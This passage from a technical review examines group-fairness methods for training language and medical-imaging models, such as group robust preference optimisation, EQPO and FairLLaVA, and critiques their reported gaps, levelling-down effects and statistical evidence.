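MaxMin cannot identify the worst-off group from preference data alone, however much data there is. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes none of that group's predicted choices, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. Developers therefore need a common zero point, such as each group's average reward under the original model, and their choice of zero point affects which group gets priority.

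### Group robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by working without a separate reward model. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

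Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Group robust preference optimisation minimises the worst group's mean loss, and updates the group weights much as group DRO does. It also adds the user's group to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. When groups' preferences conflict, adding the group to the prompt probably matters more than the weights.

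Worst-group training on preferences has the same problem with groups whose loss cannot fall very far. If a group's members split 70 to 30 on every question, no model can get its mean loss below 0.61, whereas a unanimous group's loss can approach zero. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would help here too.

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two groups. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, weighting by group size changed nothing, but the robust method reduced the worst group's loss. They then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, a variant of the method with a squared loss improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in loss between countries. The researchers acknowledge that the method has little advantage when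 groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

The survey experiment also shows that protecting groups can hide disagreement within them. The method gave more weight to badly served countries but did not protect minorities inside them. For each question, the researchers treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random alternative as the rejected one. If 55 per cent of Nigerians chose one answer and 45 per cent another, only the majority's choice would be marked as preferred in the training data.

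### When the minority supplies little data

MaxMin learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) examines how well this works when a group supplies few comparisons. A minority that supplies 1 per cent of 10,000 comparisons supplies only 100. Estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the error in the minority's reward would be about ten times as large as for a reward learned from the full dataset. MaxMin could then maximise a reward that does not match the minority's preferences. When the researchers repeated a film-review experiment from the original MaxMin paper, the minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before MaxMin brought the two groups close to parity.

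Their alternative, SharedRep, assumes that groups value many of the same things in different proportions. All the comparisons help the reward model learn a set of shared features, such as brevity or correctness, and each group has its own weights for combining them. The table gives the minority's average score, out of a maximum of about 1, in two simulated tasks:

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
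|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the groups' true rewards gave 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for maths, so both methods fell well short of what was possible. SharedRep did better at every minority share on film reviews, where both simulated groups preferred brevity. In maths, both groups put 20 per cent of the weight on correctness, but the majority put the rest on brevity and the minority put it on detailed, step-by-step explanation. SharedRep did better there only when the minority's share was 10 per cent or less. Sharing probably helps most when a group has little data of its own, and can reduce performance once the group has enough data to show a conflicting preference.

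The maths scores are also erratic. MaxMin did worse with a 5 per cent minority than with 1 per cent, and SharedRep got gradually worse as the minority supplied more data. The reported margins of error are 0.004 or less, so they presumably leave out variation between training runs.

In the paper's theory, the error in each group's reward shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however small the group. That looks too optimistic, because only a group's own members can reveal how it weighs the shared features, even if everyone's comparisons help to identify those features. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) presents a later method related to group robust preference optimisation. The method allows the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences to change between training and use, but it is also limited by the size of the smallest group. Its error bound shrinks with roughly the fourth root of that size,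 so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data from that group.

### Group relative policy optimisation

In diagnosis, the right answer does not depend on what a patient prefers, so every group can share one reward. The problem is unequal accuracy across groups. Much recent work on this problem uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the method. The "group" in its name is a set of answers to one prompt, not a demographic group. Group robust preference optimisation has the same initials but is a different method.

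For each prompt, the model writes several answers and a program gives each a reward. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, as in the policy-gradient method. If the model writes ten answers, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the advantages are:

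| Right answers out of ten | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 0.33 | −3.00 |
| 10 | 0 | None |

A patient contributes nothing to training if all ten answers are wrong or all ten are right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, between these extremes, dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts whose answers vary little. Ignoring signs, the advantages for a prompt with one right answer add up to 60 per cent of those for a prompt with five, compared with 36 per cent if the division is removed. Some researchers have proposed removing it, but that would weaken the signal from hard prompts that the model occasionally gets right.

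### How EQPO weights demographic groups

Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, add demographic weights to GRPO. They first released the method in 2025 as FairGRPO. It has four steps:

1. Normalise the rewards for each prompt, as in GRPO.
2. Find the groups, using demographic labels where they exist and clusters of prompts where they do not.
3. Divide each normalised reward by one factor for its dataset and another for its group within that dataset.
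4. Renormalise by dividing all the results by their standard deviation across the batch.

Both factors in step 3 have the same form:

$$T = \sqrt{N} \times \bar{r}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases and $\bar{r}$ is their average reward before normalisation. Small groups and groups with low rewards have a small $T$, so their cases count for more. As a group's results improve, its $T$ rises and its extra weight shrinks.

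Suppose a dataset has 100 majority cases for every minority case, and both groups have the same average reward. Under GRPO, the minority supplies 1 of every 101 cases, so it gets about 1 per cent of the training signal. Under EQPO, dividing by the square root of group size makes each minority case count ten times as much as a majority case. The total weight is then 1 for the minority and $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ for the majority, so the minority gets $1/11$ of the signal, or about 9 per cent. Inverse-frequency weighting would raise the minority's share to 50 per cent. If the minority's average reward were also half the majority's, EQPO would give the minority 17 per cent.

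Dai and colleagues chose the square root because dividing by $N$ itself produced extreme weights and unstable training. But multiplying the two factors brings back much of that instability between datasets. If two datasets have the same mix of groups and the same average reward, the formula gives them equal total weight, regardless of how many cases each contains.

A batch might contain one lung ultrasound and 400 chest X-rays. If the model gets one of its ten answers about the ultrasound right, the average reward is 0.1 for both its group and its dataset, and the formula multiplies the ultrasound's signal by 100. It multiplies an X-ray's signal by about 0.014 if the X-ray belongs to a group of 200 and the average reward is 0.5 for both the group and the dataset. The ultrasound therefore counts about 7,000 times as much as one of these X-rays, and more than all 400 together. Renormalising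 the batch does not change these proportions. Carrying the averages over from earlier batches, as group DRO does with its weights, would make such extremes rarer.

EQPO also cannot help with patients whom the model always gets wrong, although the paper criticises GRPO for ignoring hard minority cases of this kind. When every answer fails, the normalised rewards are all zero, and dividing them by any factor leaves them at zero. Such a patient contributes to training only if the model happens to find a right answer or if the reward gives partial credit.

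The paper's proof that accuracy varies less between groups under EQPO than under GRPO assumes that all groups start with about the same accuracy and that each improves in proportion to its share of the training signal. In practice, training on one group often helps another. The argument that the minority's early gains last depends on a penalty for drifting from the original model, which the researchers turned off in all their experiments.

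### Results with demographic labels

Dai and colleagues combined seven public datasets of chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, skin images and lung ultrasound. They tested three base models that process both images and text, and averaged the results over four runs. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a diagnosis, and received a reward of 1 only if the diagnosis was right. The last column below shows the gap in predictive parity, which is the difference between groups in the share of positive diagnoses that are wrong.

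| Base model | Training | F1 | F1 gap | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B | GRPO | 0.3008 | 0.0918 | 76.6% | 10.1 | 16.6 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B | EQPO | 0.3020 | 0.0526 | 78.7% | 9.3 | 22.7 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B | EQPO without labels | 0.2944 | 0.0715 | 79.2% | 7.9 | 30.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | GRPO | 0.3123 | 0.0795 | 80.0% | 8.6 | 22.4 |
| MedGemma-4B | EQPO | 0.3218 | 0.0721 | 81.8% | 8.5 | 11.7 |
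| MedGemma-4B | EQPO without labels | 0.3513 | 0.1067 | 79.2% | 7.2 | 25.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 0.2550 | 0.0973 | 80.5% | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | EQPO | 0.2647 | 0.0452 | 80.8% | 8.9 | 16.8 |

With labels, EQPO narrowed the F1 gap by 43 per cent on QoQ-Med3, 54 per cent on Qwen and only 9 per cent on MedGemma, without lowering average F1 or accuracy on any of them. The predictive parity gap widened on QoQ-Med3 and Qwen, so the reliability of a positive diagnosis depended more on the patient's group. On MedGemma, the predictive parity gap roughly halved, but the accuracy gap hardly changed.

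The paper also compares EQPO with two remedies added to GRPO, balanced sampling and group DRO. EQPO had a smaller F1 gap than either on every base model. On QoQ-Med3, for example, the gap was 0.0874 with balanced sampling and 0.0956 with group DRO. This comparison is stronger evidence for EQPO than the one with plain GRPO, although the results table doesn't report the variation between the four runs.

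An apparent misprint makes it unclear whether group DRO or EQPO had the better equity-scaled score on MedGemma. The paper calculates this score by dividing F1 by one plus the standard deviation of F1 across groups. Group DRO's printed F1 of 0.3271 and standard deviation of 0.0447 give a score of 0.3131, which is higher than EQPO's 0.3100, but the table lists group DRO's score as 0.3009. At least one of group DRO's three printed numbers must be wrong.

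The abstract reports that EQPO on MedGemma had a 27.2 per cent smaller predictive parity gap and a 12.5 per cent higher F1, but these results come from different models. The version with labels narrowed the gap relative to group DRO, but raised F1 by only 3 per cent over GRPO. The version without labels raised F1 by 12.5 per cent, but had a wider gap than GRPO. The abstract of the earlier release, *FairGRPO*, reported that F1 rose by 3.8 per cent and its standard deviation fell by up to 28.9 per cent. The current figure for the fall in standard deviation, 43.9 per cent, is for QoQ-Med3, but the fall on MedGemma is about 8 per cent.

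On MedGemma, F1 rose for 25 of 33 demographic groups, stayed the same for one and fell for seven. The paper describes little or no harm to younger patients, but on the HAM10000 skin images, F1 fell from 0.383 to 0.302 for patients aged 18 to 25 and from 0.262 to 0.186 for those aged 26 to 50. It rose from 0.222 to 0.309 for those aged 51 to 75. The gap between age groups therefore narrowed partly because F1 fell for younger patients, and those aged 26 to 50 ended up with the lowest F1 of any age group. Older patients did not always gain, as F1 on mammograms fell from 0.238 to 0.205 for the oldest women.

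Some of these changes could be chance. The CheXpert test set has only 225 records, split among four age bands and scored on 14 labels. The 33 groups also overlap, because the count includes the same patients once by age and again by sex.

The main experiments provide limited evidence about report writing, because fluent and nonsensical explanations receive the same reward if the diagnosis is right. In a short test of 50 training steps on QoQ-Med3, another language model also scored the quality of the reasoning. EQPO did better than GRPO with balanced sampling on 10 of 11 measures. A developer could use EQPO with a reward for correct findings in a whole report, but these experiments do not test that.

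### Clusters in place of labels

When demographic labels are missing, EQPO groups the prompts in each dataset by their rewards. The ten answers to a prompt produce a list of ten rewards, such as 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The k-means algorithm clusters prompts with similar lists, and EQPO treats each cluster as a demographic group.

The order of the rewards in these lists is arbitrary. The model samples its ten answers independently, so one patient's third answer has no connection with another patient's third answer. Suppose the model is right half the time for patients X and Y, and always right for patient Z. If the lists are compared position by position, X's list will differ in five places on average from Y's, even though the two cases are equally difficult, and it will differ just as much from Z's.

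K-means compares each list with the average of a cluster, which removes some of this noise. With two clusters, it would probably still separate mostly easy cases from mostly hard ones. Any further clusters could easily reflect only which positions happened to hold the right answers. When every reward is 0 or 1, the number of right answers is the only useful information in the list, so clustering on that number would be simpler and more reliable.

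The method without labels is therefore close to hard-case selection, with soft weights instead of a cut-off. On two of the datasets, clusters with more older patients had average multipliers of 2.113 and 0.936, while the clusters for everyone else had 0.001, so most patients in those datasets had almost no influence on training. If the clusters capture difficulty, a developer could group prompts by difficulty directly. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this by applying group DRO to difficulty levels in mathematical reasoning.

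The clusters matched demographic groups only weakly, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.109 (1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement). The match was clearer in some datasets. In the mammogram data, for example, patients over 75 made up 33 per cent of one cluster and 3 per cent of the other. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters might reflect scanner type or hospital instead of demographics.

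They also found that by the end of training, cluster assignments were identical at consecutive checkpoints in six of the seven datasets. This is not necessarily a good sign, because the model samples new answers each time, so borderline prompts should occasionally change clusters. Perfect stability could mean that nearly all the prompts were in one cluster, or that the model had begun to give consistently right or consistently wrong answers to each prompt. GRPO cannot learn from a prompt whose ten answers all receive the same reward, regardless of how the prompts are clustered.

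An experiment on QoQ-Med3 compared reward-based clusters with random ones to help show what the rewards contribute. The F1 gap was 0.0924 without clusters, 0.0810 with random clusters and 0.0715 with reward-based clusters. Random clusters contain no information about patients, yet they produced more than half of the reduction seen with reward-based clusters. Some of their effect may come from rescaling the rewards, and some from variation between runs. The reward-based clusters did better than the random ones on every fairness measure, so they probably capture something useful about difficulty.

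Leaving out the labels had inconsistent effects on fairness between models. On QoQ-Med3, it still narrowed the F1 gap compared with GRPO, but average F1 fell slightly. On MedGemma, average F1 rose from 0.3123 to 0.3513, the highest in that comparison, but the F1 gap widened from 0.0795 to 0.1067. The gap in the share of ill patients whom the model correctly identified also widened, from 6.5 to 11.6 points. Training harder on difficult cases raised MedGemma's average F1 but did not mainly benefit the groups that needed it most.

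## Whether smaller gaps cost accuracy, and who gains

A gap between two groups closes when the worse-served group improves, when the better-served group declines, or when both move. In the invented figures below, group A has 80 per cent of the patients and group B has 20 per cent:

| Model | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 80% | 70% | 10 | 78.0% |
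| B improves | 80% | 76% | 4 | 79.2% |
| A declines | 74% | 70% | 4 | 73.2% |
| Both move | 78% | 74% | 4 | 77.2% |
| Both decline | 72% | 68% | 4 | 71.2% |
| Both improve | 90% | 75% | 15 | 87.0% |

Four of these models have the same gap, but patients would probably not consider them equally good. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one group gains and no group loses. "B improves" and "Both improve" meet this test, even though "Both improve" widens the gap. Minimax fairness ranks models by their worst group's result, which group DRO also aims to improve. It would rank "B improves" first, with 76 per cent, and "Both improve" second, with 75. It would rank average-loss training and "A declines" equally, because B scores 70 per cent under both.

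Overall accuracy, like average loss, can hide a large drop in accuracy for a small group. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy changed by up to about 2 per cent with their medical method, and a change of that size could hide such a drop. For instance, if an overall drop of 0.8 points fell entirely on a group with 5 per cent of the patients, accuracy for that group would fall by 16 points.

### The glaucoma experiment

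Papers often argue that a model has become fairer because its gap shrank. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The change is larger than chance would produce.
2. The worst-served group gained.
3. The score tracks a real benefit to patients.

The glaucoma experiment of Gu and colleagues reported a 69 per cent reduction in the gap but supports none of them. They fine-tuned the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it on 2,000 eye photographs, with one training run per method. Besides the soft-accuracy penalty, they tried inverse-frequency weighting, with an upper limit of 10 on each group's weight. The weighting cut the gap between ethnic groups from 3.80 to 1.17 points. Their percentages match these numbers of right answers:

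| Training | Non-Hispanic (1,816 patients) | Hispanic (76) | Unknown ethnicity (108) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 908 (50.00%) | 41 (53.95%) | 54 (50.00%) | 3.95 |
| Average loss | 970 (53.41%) | 43 (56.58%) | 57 (52.78%) | 3.80 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | 965 (53.14%) | 41 (53.95%) | 57 (52.78%) | 1.17 |
| Soft-accuracy penalty | 971 (53.47%) | 44 (57.89%) | 56 (51.85%) | 6.04 |
| Weighting and penalty | 969 (53.36%) | 43 (56.58%) | 57 (52.78%) | 3.80 |

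No group gained from the weighting. The model gave 57 right answers for patients of unknown ethnicity, the worst-served group, both with and without it. The gap narrowed because the model gave two fewer right answers for Hispanic patients, which returned that group to its level before fine-tuning. It also gave five fewer for non-Hispanic patients.

Gu and colleagues focused on ethnicity partly because glaucoma is two to three times as common among Hispanic people. But predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients in every row of the table, so the rule gave the maximum weight to the group that least needed it. If the software followed the printed formula, Hispanic patients and those of unknown ethnicity together accounted for about 95 per cent of the training objective, yet accuracy did not improve for either group.

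The measured gaps are also too small to show that there was a real gap to begin with. Two of the three groups are so small that chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points in this test set, even if a model were equally accurate for all three, and every gap in the table is smaller than that.

The 4.51-point gap between men and women is more likely to be real than the race gap, because the groups are much larger (roughly 860 men and 1,140 women) and the difference is about two standard errors. A version that combined the weighting and the penalty narrowed it only slightly, to 3.89 points. The same combination, trained separately for race, narrowed the race gap from 4.36 to 1.74 points, but given the sizes of the racial groups, chance alone would produce a gap of nearly 5 points.

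The ethnicity gap varied erratically with the penalty's weight. It was 2.10 points at a weight of 0.1, 6.04 at 0.5 and 2.01 at 1.0. Gu and colleagues suggest that the middle setting over-optimised for Hispanic patients, and they recommend a weight of 1.0. But the penalty pushes down whichever group has the highest soft accuracy, so it should have held Hispanic patients back if they also led on that measure. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the result at 0.5 differs from that of average-loss training by one Hispanic patient and one patient of unknown ethnicity.

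Even a real reduction in the gap would have mattered little at this level of accuracy. All the fine-tuned models were right between 53 and 54 per cent of the time, and random guessing would, in the long run, be right half the time for every group, leaving no gap. Accuracy also treats a missed case of glaucoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose two groups each contain 50 ill and 50 healthy patients. A model that misses 5 cases and raises 15 false alarms in the first group, and misses 15 cases and raises 5 false alarms in the second, is 80 per cent accurate for both, but it misses three times as many cases in the second. Gu and colleagues report only accuracy for each group, so readers can't tell whether their models have a difference of this kind.

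### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that much research on fairness rewards results like these. They object to levelling down, in which a developer closes a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else.

They illustrate it with an imaginary model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. A developer can move some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with those the model is least certain about. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Eventually the harm from extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of finding more cancers, while some of the gap remains. The developer can still close it by moving some White patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but this leaves more cancers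 undetected among White patients without finding any more among Black patients.

Ordinary model selection encourages developers to narrow the gap partly by lowering recall, the share of cancers that the model finds, in the better-served group. Recall is equal whether the model finds 90 per cent of cancers in both groups or 10 per cent in both, and developers usually pick the most accurate model whose gap is small enough. Changing low-confidence answers reduces accuracy only slightly, so the way to equalise recall with the least loss of accuracy is to change such answers in both groups, in opposite directions. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-served group's recall would mean overriding higher-confidence answers.

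Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The disadvantaged group's results improved while the advantaged group's got worse. They acknowledge that these tests can't show whether the losses were necessary for the gains. They also criticise reporting only the difference between groups, because it makes it impossible to see who lost.

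Group DRO should be less prone to levelling down than a penalty on the gap, because making the best group worse does nothing to reduce the worst group's loss. In practice the worst group can lose as well. Tan, Wang and colleagues, in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, compared group DRO with average-loss training on three collections of medical images. The table gives AUC in per cent, averaged over three runs:

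| Images and groups | Worst group, average loss | Worst group, group DRO | Gap, average loss | Gap, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, by sex | 82.78 | 83.42 | 2.76 | 2.17 |
| Skin, by age | 75.13 | 74.48 | 13.05 | 12.23 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 81.53 | 81.43 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| Chest X-rays, by race | 81.70 | 81.39 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Glaucoma, by sex | 80.54 | 80.66 | 2.36 | 2.15 |
| Glaucoma, by race | 78.13 | 78.83 | 6.58 | 6.28 |

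Group DRO narrowed all six gaps, but the worst group improved in only three cases. In the other three, including both chest X-ray comparisons, the gap narrowed because every group did worse and the better-served group lost more. Measuring only the gaps would hide these losses. The changes are small, so some may be due to chance.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that methods that equalised chest X-ray classifiers' results between groups did so by worsening them for everyone. More recently, EQPO narrowed the age gap on skin images partly by lowering F1 for younger patients.

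Philosophers used levelling down as an objection to egalitarianism long before anyone applied it to machine learning. If equality is good in itself, then abolishing a city's public housing would be an improvement in one respect, because nobody would have more public housing than anyone else. Critics of egalitarianism reply that a change can't be good in any respect if it is good for nobody.

A strict egalitarian, who cares only about equality, would accept the conclusion about housing. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that most egalitarians are pluralists, who value welfare as well as equality. A pluralist can say that levelling down improves things in one respect but is still wrong overall, because the loss of welfare matters more. Others value equality for its effects, such as preventing stigma or resentment. For them, levelling down is justified only if it has those effects, and Mittelstadt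 and colleagues argue that it can itself stigmatise people and weaken solidarity. Both pluralists and those who value equality for its effects can condemn a medical method that leaves more cancers undetected merely to equalise two numbers.

The case is different when groups compete for something scarce, such as places at a follow-up clinic. Unlike a correct X-ray report, a place given to one patient is unavailable to another. If a model finds 90 per cent of cancers among White patients and 70 per cent among Black patients, White patients will fill more than their share of the places. Sending fewer of them for follow-up would free places for Black patients. A model's capacity is also limited, so improving accuracy for other groups may require some loss of accuracy for the better-served group. The objection doesn't apply when one group's loss helps another, although people may still disagree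 about how large a loss is acceptable.

### Minimum standards and no-harm rules

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which set a level that every group must reach. A hospital might require a screening model to find at least 85 per cent of cancers in each group. If the model already finds 90 per cent among White patients, the rule gives the developer no reason to reduce that figure, and a gap of up to 5 points can remain. Someone still has to choose a level high enough to have an effect, and the model may be unable to reach it for a group whose images contain too little evidence.

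Tan and colleagues start from a no-harm rule instead. For every group $g$, the new model $f$ must satisfy

$$L_g(f) \le L_g(f_{\text{avg}})$$

where $f_{\text{avg}}$ is the model from average-loss training. Their method, FairSDE, trains a specialised model for each group as well as one pooled model for everyone. It then compares them on held-out patients and decides which one each group should get. A solution always exists, because every group can keep the pooled model. One version of the method maximises the worst group's score. Another minimises the gap, with some credit for overall accuracy.

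On average over three runs, FairSDE raised the worst group's AUC in all six comparisons in the table above. Its results by sex on the glaucoma images also show a weakness in the no-harm rule. In one run, the specialised models had AUCs of 82.17 and 83.13 for the two sexes, compared with 80.45 and 82.02 for the pooled model. The gap-minimising version gave the first group its specialised model and left the second with the pooled one, which reduced the gap from 0.95 to 0.15. Neither group did worse than under average-loss training, but the second did not get the better model that the researchers had already trained. To prevent this, a developer would have to compare each group's result with that of the best available model, or remove the gap from the objective.

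The rule can also fail on new patients. In another run, the version that maximises the worst group's score chose a specialised model with a test AUC of 83.66, slightly below the pooled model's 83.80. Such mistakes become more likely as groups get smaller. The method also requires each patient's group label in daily use, whereas group DRO requires it only for training.

A different safeguard limits how much the average loss can rise. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, applied it to system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a chatbot's answers. They left the model unchanged and searched for the mix of prompts with the lowest worst-case loss across 24 groups of questions and three measures of quality. They allowed the average loss to be at most 0.5 per cent higher than that of the best single prompt. Compared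 with using no system prompt, the method reduced the worst-case loss by 13.7 per cent and the average loss by 13.1 per cent.

A limit on the average loss doesn't fully protect any one group. With 24 equally weighted groups, a 0.5 per cent rise in the average could come from a 12 per cent rise for one typical group and no change for the rest. The worst-case objective limits this, because no group's loss can exceed the maximum that the method is minimising. Both limits hold only for the questions that Xu and colleagues used to choose the prompts.

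### FairLLaVA's gaps and overall scores

The most detailed comparison for written X-ray reports comes from Bhosale and colleagues. While their FairLLaVA model learns to write reports, a small classifier tries to guess the patient's race, sex and age group from the model's internal representation. Training then changes the representation so that the guesses fail. The researchers compared it with LLaVA-Rad and with three other remedies on MIMIC-CXR:

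| Model or remedy | RadGraph-F1 | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | GREEN | GREEN race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 29.80 | 6.20 | 19.97 | 2.23 | 35.82 | 8.02 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | 20.76 | 5.27 | 8.58 | 1.10 | 24.38 | 5.50 |
| Balanced sampling | 25.55 | 7.66 | 7.49 | 0.60 | 34.61 | 15.25 |
| Separately trained classifier | 10.61 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 9.36 | 3.00 |
| FairLLaVA | 28.52 | 3.50 | 5.60 | 0.47 | 34.32 | 9.97 |

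The three gaps in the middle are for RadGraph-F1. FairLLaVA narrowed all of them and lowered the overall score by 1.28 points, far less than the other remedies did. The score still fell, although the abstract describes the method as reducing disparities "without compromising overall performance". On GREEN, the overall score fell by 1.5 points and the race gap widened.

If the overall score is an average over the test set's 896 women and 1,104 men, the gaps and overall scores imply that the worse-served sex had a RadGraph-F1 of roughly 28.7 under LLaVA-Rad and 28.3 under FairLLaVA. The better-served sex fell from about 30.9 to 28.8. The gap between men and women therefore narrowed because the better-served sex lost about two points, while the other gained nothing.

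For age, the same summary figures fit two opposite accounts. Only 87 of the 2,000 test cases came from the youngest group, those under about 45. If the two older groups had equal scores, the RadGraph-F1 results could have been either of these:

| Model | Youngest ahead: youngest | Youngest ahead: others | Youngest behind: youngest | Youngest behind: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 48.9 | 28.9 | 10.7 | 30.7 |
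| FairLLaVA | 33.9 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 28.8 |

Two different changes would produce the same overall scores and the same gaps. If the youngest patients were ahead, FairLLaVA lowered their score by 15 points and helped nobody. If they were behind, it raised their score by more than 12 points and lowered everyone else's by about 2. Minimax fairness would rule out the first change and favour the second.

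Controlling for the other attributes also changes the results. With sex and age group held fixed, the RadGraph-F1 race gap fell only from 3.59 to 3.26, while the GREEN race gap, which rose without these controls, fell from 6.30 to 4.78. The age gap also narrowed with the controls, from 10.38 to 7.33 on RadGraph-F1, which is the clearest sign of a real change in how the model treats groups. Training against one attribute alone typically improved the equity-scaled score for that attribute and worsened it for the other two.

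Results on PadChest, a Spanish collection, look more like a Pareto improvement. FairLLaVA raised RadGraph-F1 from 15.35 to 15.66 and GREEN from 39.78 to 40.03, and it slightly narrowed the sex gap on both. With two groups, these figures imply that women and men each gained a fraction of a point. The age gap on GREEN fell only from 31.52 to 30.53, and a gap that large matters far more to patients than the improvement does.

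Bhosale and colleagues also compared FairLLaVA with an older method by Chen and colleagues, using an equity-scaled CheXpert score. FairLLaVA scored about 69 and the older method about 24. For each method, the scores by race, age and sex differ by less than a point, so gaps between groups can have had little influence on the scores. The difference between the two methods mainly reflects how well the underlying models write reports, so it is weak evidence about which training method is fairer.

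### UniRG-CXR and non-significant differences

Better training for everyone might make group selection unnecessary. A possible example is UniRG-CXR, a report generator that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. They describe no group weights, demographic balancing or fairness term, and the rewards compare each report with its reference in the same way for every patient. The model may still use patients' age and sex, which appear in one published example of its input.

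Liu and colleagues made 12 comparisons by sex, age and race on CheXpert Plus, found no statistically significant difference, and concluded that the model was fair. The model also scored higher than the next-best model for every group. This suggests that general improvements can benefit all groups at once, though not necessarily equally.

A non-significant result means only that chance could plausibly explain the difference. On an inverted form of RadCliQ, where higher is better, reports for White women averaged 1.13 and those for non-White women 0.92, a difference of 0.22 when calculated before rounding. In a separate test on MIMIC-CXR, UniRG-CXR led MAIRA-2, a rival model, by 0.25, which Liu and colleagues treated as a clear advance. The difference between the two patient groups is nearly as large, so it deserves attention too.

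Because the difference of 0.22 is non-significant, its standard error must be at least about 0.11, and a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from zero or below to about 0.44 or above. The data are therefore compatible with no difference between these women and with a difference twice as large as the one observed.

To show that two groups are served about equally, a developer should first choose the largest acceptable difference, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. For a limit of 0.05, the standard error would have to be about 0.025 even if the true difference were zero. That would take almost 4,000 examinations, nearly 20 times the 200 in the CheXpert Plus test set, which was the smallest public test set in the paper. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 2,347 examinations and demographic data, so a more informative comparison was possible.

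### Whether a narrower gap survives a change of hospital

All of these gaps depend on the patients in the test set, and a hospital that adopts a model will have different patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on images from five other collections. Their six training methods included average-loss training, balanced sampling, group DRO and two methods that remove demographic information from a model's representation.

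On new images from the original hospital, several methods worked well. When average-loss models were used to detect an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some models trained with group DRO or without demographic information closed that gap with a similar overall AUC. For recognising healthy images, however, fairer models had lower F1 and larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the true rates.

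A high AUC at the original hospital reliably predicted a high AUC elsewhere, but a small gap there often did not predict a small gap elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between a model's age gap at the original hospital and its age gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with groups defined by sex and race together, the correlation was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another 3.

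The reason is that a new hospital can affect groups unequally. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the error rates of two groups, then

$$\text{new gap} - \text{old gap} = (\text{change in } E_1) - (\text{change in } E_2)$$

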